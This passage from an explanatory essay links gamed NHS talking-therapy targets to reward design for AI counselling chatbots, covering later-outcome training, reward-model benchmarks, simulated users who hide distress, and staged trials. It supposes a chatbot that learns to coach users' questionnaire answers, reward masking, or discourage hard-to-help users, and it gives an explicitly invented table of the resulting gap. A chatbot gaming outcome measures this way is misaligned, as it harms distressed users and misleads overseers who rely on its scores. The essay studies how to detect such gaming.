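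The service can easily meet the recovery target without helping everyone equally. With a cut-off of 10, a patient whose score falls from 10 to 9 counts as recovered, but one whose score falls from 24 to 12 does not. The service therefore also has a target for reliable improvement, which requires a patient's score to improve by a large enough amount. In May 2026, NHS England (2026) reported 50.7% recovery and 68.6% reliable improvement, just above the targets of 50% and 68%.

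Both figures leave out people who never finished a course. NHS England (2026) reports that in June 2026, 26,698 people met a stricter definition of recovery that also requires reliable improvement. They made up 48.1% of those who finished a course and had started as clinical cases, but only 17% of the 160,175 referrals that ended that month. The 17% is not a fair success rate, since some of the people referred presumably needed a different service or no longer wanted treatment. *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, a study of one English region, suggests a better measure, the percentage of people starting treatment who recover.

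The psychotherapist and researcher Elizabeth Cotton surveyed 650 IAPT workers in 2019, and 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data, according to the British Sociological Association (2021). Managers reportedly encouraged therapists to coach patients towards positive answers, repeat questionnaires until the result was good, and fill in forms for patients who had left. BACP's *Slaves to the machine* describes a counsellor who had worked with refugees and asylum seekers for ten years and had to stop because their recovery rates were lowering the service's results.

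Therapists who were asked to manipulate data may not have complied, and staff with a grievance may have been more likely to answer the survey. *NHS mental health therapists pressurised to exaggerate success rates, expert claims* (Dalton, 2021) quotes the NHS's mental health director as saying that patients give their views outside sessions, without the therapist present. No trial has assigned some services to targets and others to feedback alone, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gaming the targets caused.

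A chatbot has no manager and no contract to lose, and it can't fill in a user's form unless the developer gives it access. But it could learn to coach users on their answers or discourage people who are hard to help. It would not need to understand the target to learn this, as long as training gave it a higher reward when those things happened.

### A mode for long-term well-being

In *Position* (August 2026), Anderson, Kumar and colleagues proposed using later outcomes more directly. They want AI companies to offer at least one widely available, optional mode optimised for long-term well-being rather than approval of the next reply. They organise the design around three choices.

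The first is the time horizon, as the mode would aim for delayed outcomes such as less regret, greater clarity and progress towards a person's goals. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship.

The second is whose interests count. The mode would limit harm to other people, damage to people's shared understanding of facts, and differences in which groups the system agrees with or challenges. A reward based only on the user's satisfaction would not measure how the system's advice affects her husband.

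The third is the AI's role. The user could pick a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks with her, or a coach that challenges her. If the AI disagreed with her, it would have to give a short reason, and she could overrule it.

Anderson and colleagues would collect follow-ups for evaluation first and train on them only where researchers had validated them. They describe three kinds of training signal:

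- Markers of good conduct in a single reply, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, are the cheapest.
- Models that predict a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part cost more.
- Comparing whole series of conversations by how people felt afterwards is the most expensive.

They also discuss a way to spread a late reward over earlier replies without changing which behaviour earns the most, but note that this method doesn't determine which outcome a developer should choose.

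They expect objections about privacy, noise and paternalism. In response, they propose collecting little data, asking permission and letting users leave the mode, though they accept that labels and default settings can still steer people. They also argue that changing only the app and not the training would not be enough, because a model trained for approval would keep undermining the new design.

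The proposal has two weaknesses when users mask their distress. It still relies on users to report their own regret and clarity, and someone with a strict coach may not want to admit that she ignored its advice. The mode also helps only people who choose it, and the woman who opened an app to talk about something other than her grief would probably stay in the default mode.

### Rewarding conduct, checking outcomes

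A developer could train the system only on the easiest of the three signals to collect, rewarding good conduct in the conversation and using later outcomes as a check. As in TherapyGym, the system would get quick feedback and wouldn't lose points when a good question makes someone sadder. It also wouldn't be rewarded for changing how users answer a questionnaire three months later.

Good conduct may not help users, so the developer uses held-out outcomes to check whether it does. If people who used a version with better conduct scores are no better off after three months, the developer knows that the conduct standard needs work. Revising the standard lets the outcomes influence the system, but only through a person's judgement and a few times a year.

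For now, training on a conduct standard and using outcomes to check it looks safer than training on outcomes. If the standard is mistaken, the outcome measure can still reveal the problem. Rewarding the system for outcomes can distort that measure, leaving no reliable evidence that something is wrong. This argument is weaker for outcomes that a chatbot can't easily distort, such as whether someone has opened a letter from a lender.

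It also depends on recognising good conduct, which reward models do imperfectly. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 reward models on 118 counselling cases of six sessions each. The test pairs a counsellor's original reply with one a language model wrote to contain a subtle fault, such as failing to listen. Three licensed practitioners reviewed a sample of 200 pairs and preferred the original reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

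The best reward model overall chose the original in 86.5% of pairs, but in only 67% of cases when it had to pick from five replies. Zhou and colleagues treat this drop as a sign that pairs overstate how reliable reward models are, but four flawed replies also give a model four chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, 86.5% accuracy on pairs would lead to 56% on groups of five, which is lower than the model's actual score. The drop still matters for training because training generates many replies and reinforces whichever ones the reward model overrates.

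Six leading reward models averaged 85.8% accuracy on pairs involving misbehaviour by the therapist, but 79.4% on pairs involving harmful effects of treatment, such as losing hope or developing more problems. Treatment effects of this kind tend to build up over several sessions. None of the 16 models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may do better. The original replies, some from synthetic cases, are also not always the best a counsellor could give.

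### Simulated users with something to hide

Before real people use a design, its developer can simulate users whose felt and shown distress can differ, and test whether the design rewards masking. RLVER and EIBench didn't do this.

The simulator stores two numbers for each user, her felt distress and the share of it she hides. After every reply, one model updates both numbers. A second model receives only the distress she shows and writes her next message, so her words can't reveal how much distress she feels. Training uses only the messages or a score calculated from them. The developer records felt distress throughout but never uses it as a reward. The table gives an invented result for one typical user.

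| Stage of training | Felt distress | Share hidden | Shown distress | Gain on the proxy | Real gain | Goodhart gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 8 | 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early | 7 | 0.25 | 5.25 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Middle | 6.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Late | 7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The distress users show falls at every stage of training, but they feel best in the middle. A developer who measured only shown distress would keep training past that point.

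Two further runs help explain such a result. In one, replies can't change the hidden share, which shows how the system behaves when masking is impossible. In the other, the reward is based on felt distress, which shows how much relief the system could learn to give. The developer should then vary how strongly a change of subject increases hiding. Nobody knows how strong this effect really is, so the most useful finding is how strong it must be before each reward design starts to favour masking.

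The test depends on realistic simulated users, and most simulated users are too easy to help. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "counselor-following" pattern in which simulated clients stop resisting after a few turns and agree with whatever the counsellor suggests. Qin and colleagues built clients whose resistance depends on their beliefs and on what the counsellor says, and tried 19 counselling models on them. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 got the highest marks from an automated judge on most measures, but with resistant clients they tended to give safe explanations and ask for information. The clients' mood appeared to improve, which Qin and colleagues attribute to less contact with negative material. Changing the subject can raise a mood score in a similar way.

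The paper concludes that human ratings contradict the judge. However, the practitioners rated only six models, none of them general-purpose. The claim that GPT-5.4 and competing models are avoidant is therefore based on counts of the strategies they used, not on expert ratings of their conversations.

*PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating what a client feels from what she shows. Its simulator picks an emotional reaction and then a behaviour before it writes a reply. It also keeps a trust level between 1 and 4 and gives each memory a trust threshold, so a client may mention poor sleep early but keep a childhood rejection to herself. Annotators with a background in psychology rated the simulator's realism at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for the best of three older simulators.

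When Sabour and colleagues removed the steps that choose a reaction and a behaviour from the simulator, annotators' realism rating fell to 3.55, but an automated judge's rating rose slightly. A developer who relied on the judge would have chosen the version that annotators found less realistic.

But resistance differs from masking, because a client who argues or goes silent gives the counsellor a warning, while one who says "I'm fine, thanks" seems to be cooperating. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their count of resistance may miss clients who change the subject politely. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, include "compliant" resistance, which sounds closer to masking, among the five types their simulated clients can show. They also train the simulator to work out a client's motives before writing her reply. A masking test could use that step, as long as the motives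 stay hidden from the system in training.

### A trial in stages

A design that passes in simulation could still fail with people, so the first human stage should be small, with adults in mild distress and clinicians on call. The developer should write down beforehand when the trial would stop. For example, if about 5% of people would get clearly worse even without the system, the rule might be to stop when 10 of the first 100 users get clearly worse. If the system adds no harm, the chance of stopping by mistake is about 3%. If the true rate is 15%, the chance of stopping is about 94%. But if it is 8%, the trial will usually continue, so a small first stage can rule out only large harms.

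In the second stage, the developer randomly assigns people to the new version or the current one, using thousands of people because any benefit may be small. The main outcome should be a measure that played no part in training or in choosing between versions, such as interviews by outside clinicians who don't know which version each person used.

The comparison can also help detect masking. If the new version is ahead by 0.30 standard deviations on the tone of people's messages but by only 0.02 in the interviews, the gap of 0.28 is a reason to hold back the release. Masking could explain the gap, but the new version might also just make conversations more pleasant.

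The trial should follow up people who leave as carefully as those who stay. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users leave, and the 700 who remain report an average distress of 6. The researchers could pick 60 of the 300 at random and try hard to reach them, by phoning and offering payment, instead of sending all 300 one more email. If those 60 average 9, the best estimate for the whole group is (700 × 6 + 300 × 9) / 1,000, or 6.9. Some people still won't respond, so the trial should also report how the result would change if they were doing much worse.

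The larger stage needs its own stopping rule, which should state how often the researchers will look at the results. If they test for a difference at the usual 5% level five times, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, so each test has to be stricter. The rule should also cover harm that questionnaires may miss, such as more emergencies in the new group or a clear rise in the number of people who leave and turn out to be worse when the researchers reach them.

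If the trial fails and the developer uses the interviews to work out what to fix, the next version will partly reflect what the interviews measure. The next trial then needs new participants and at least one outcome the developer hasn't yet seen.
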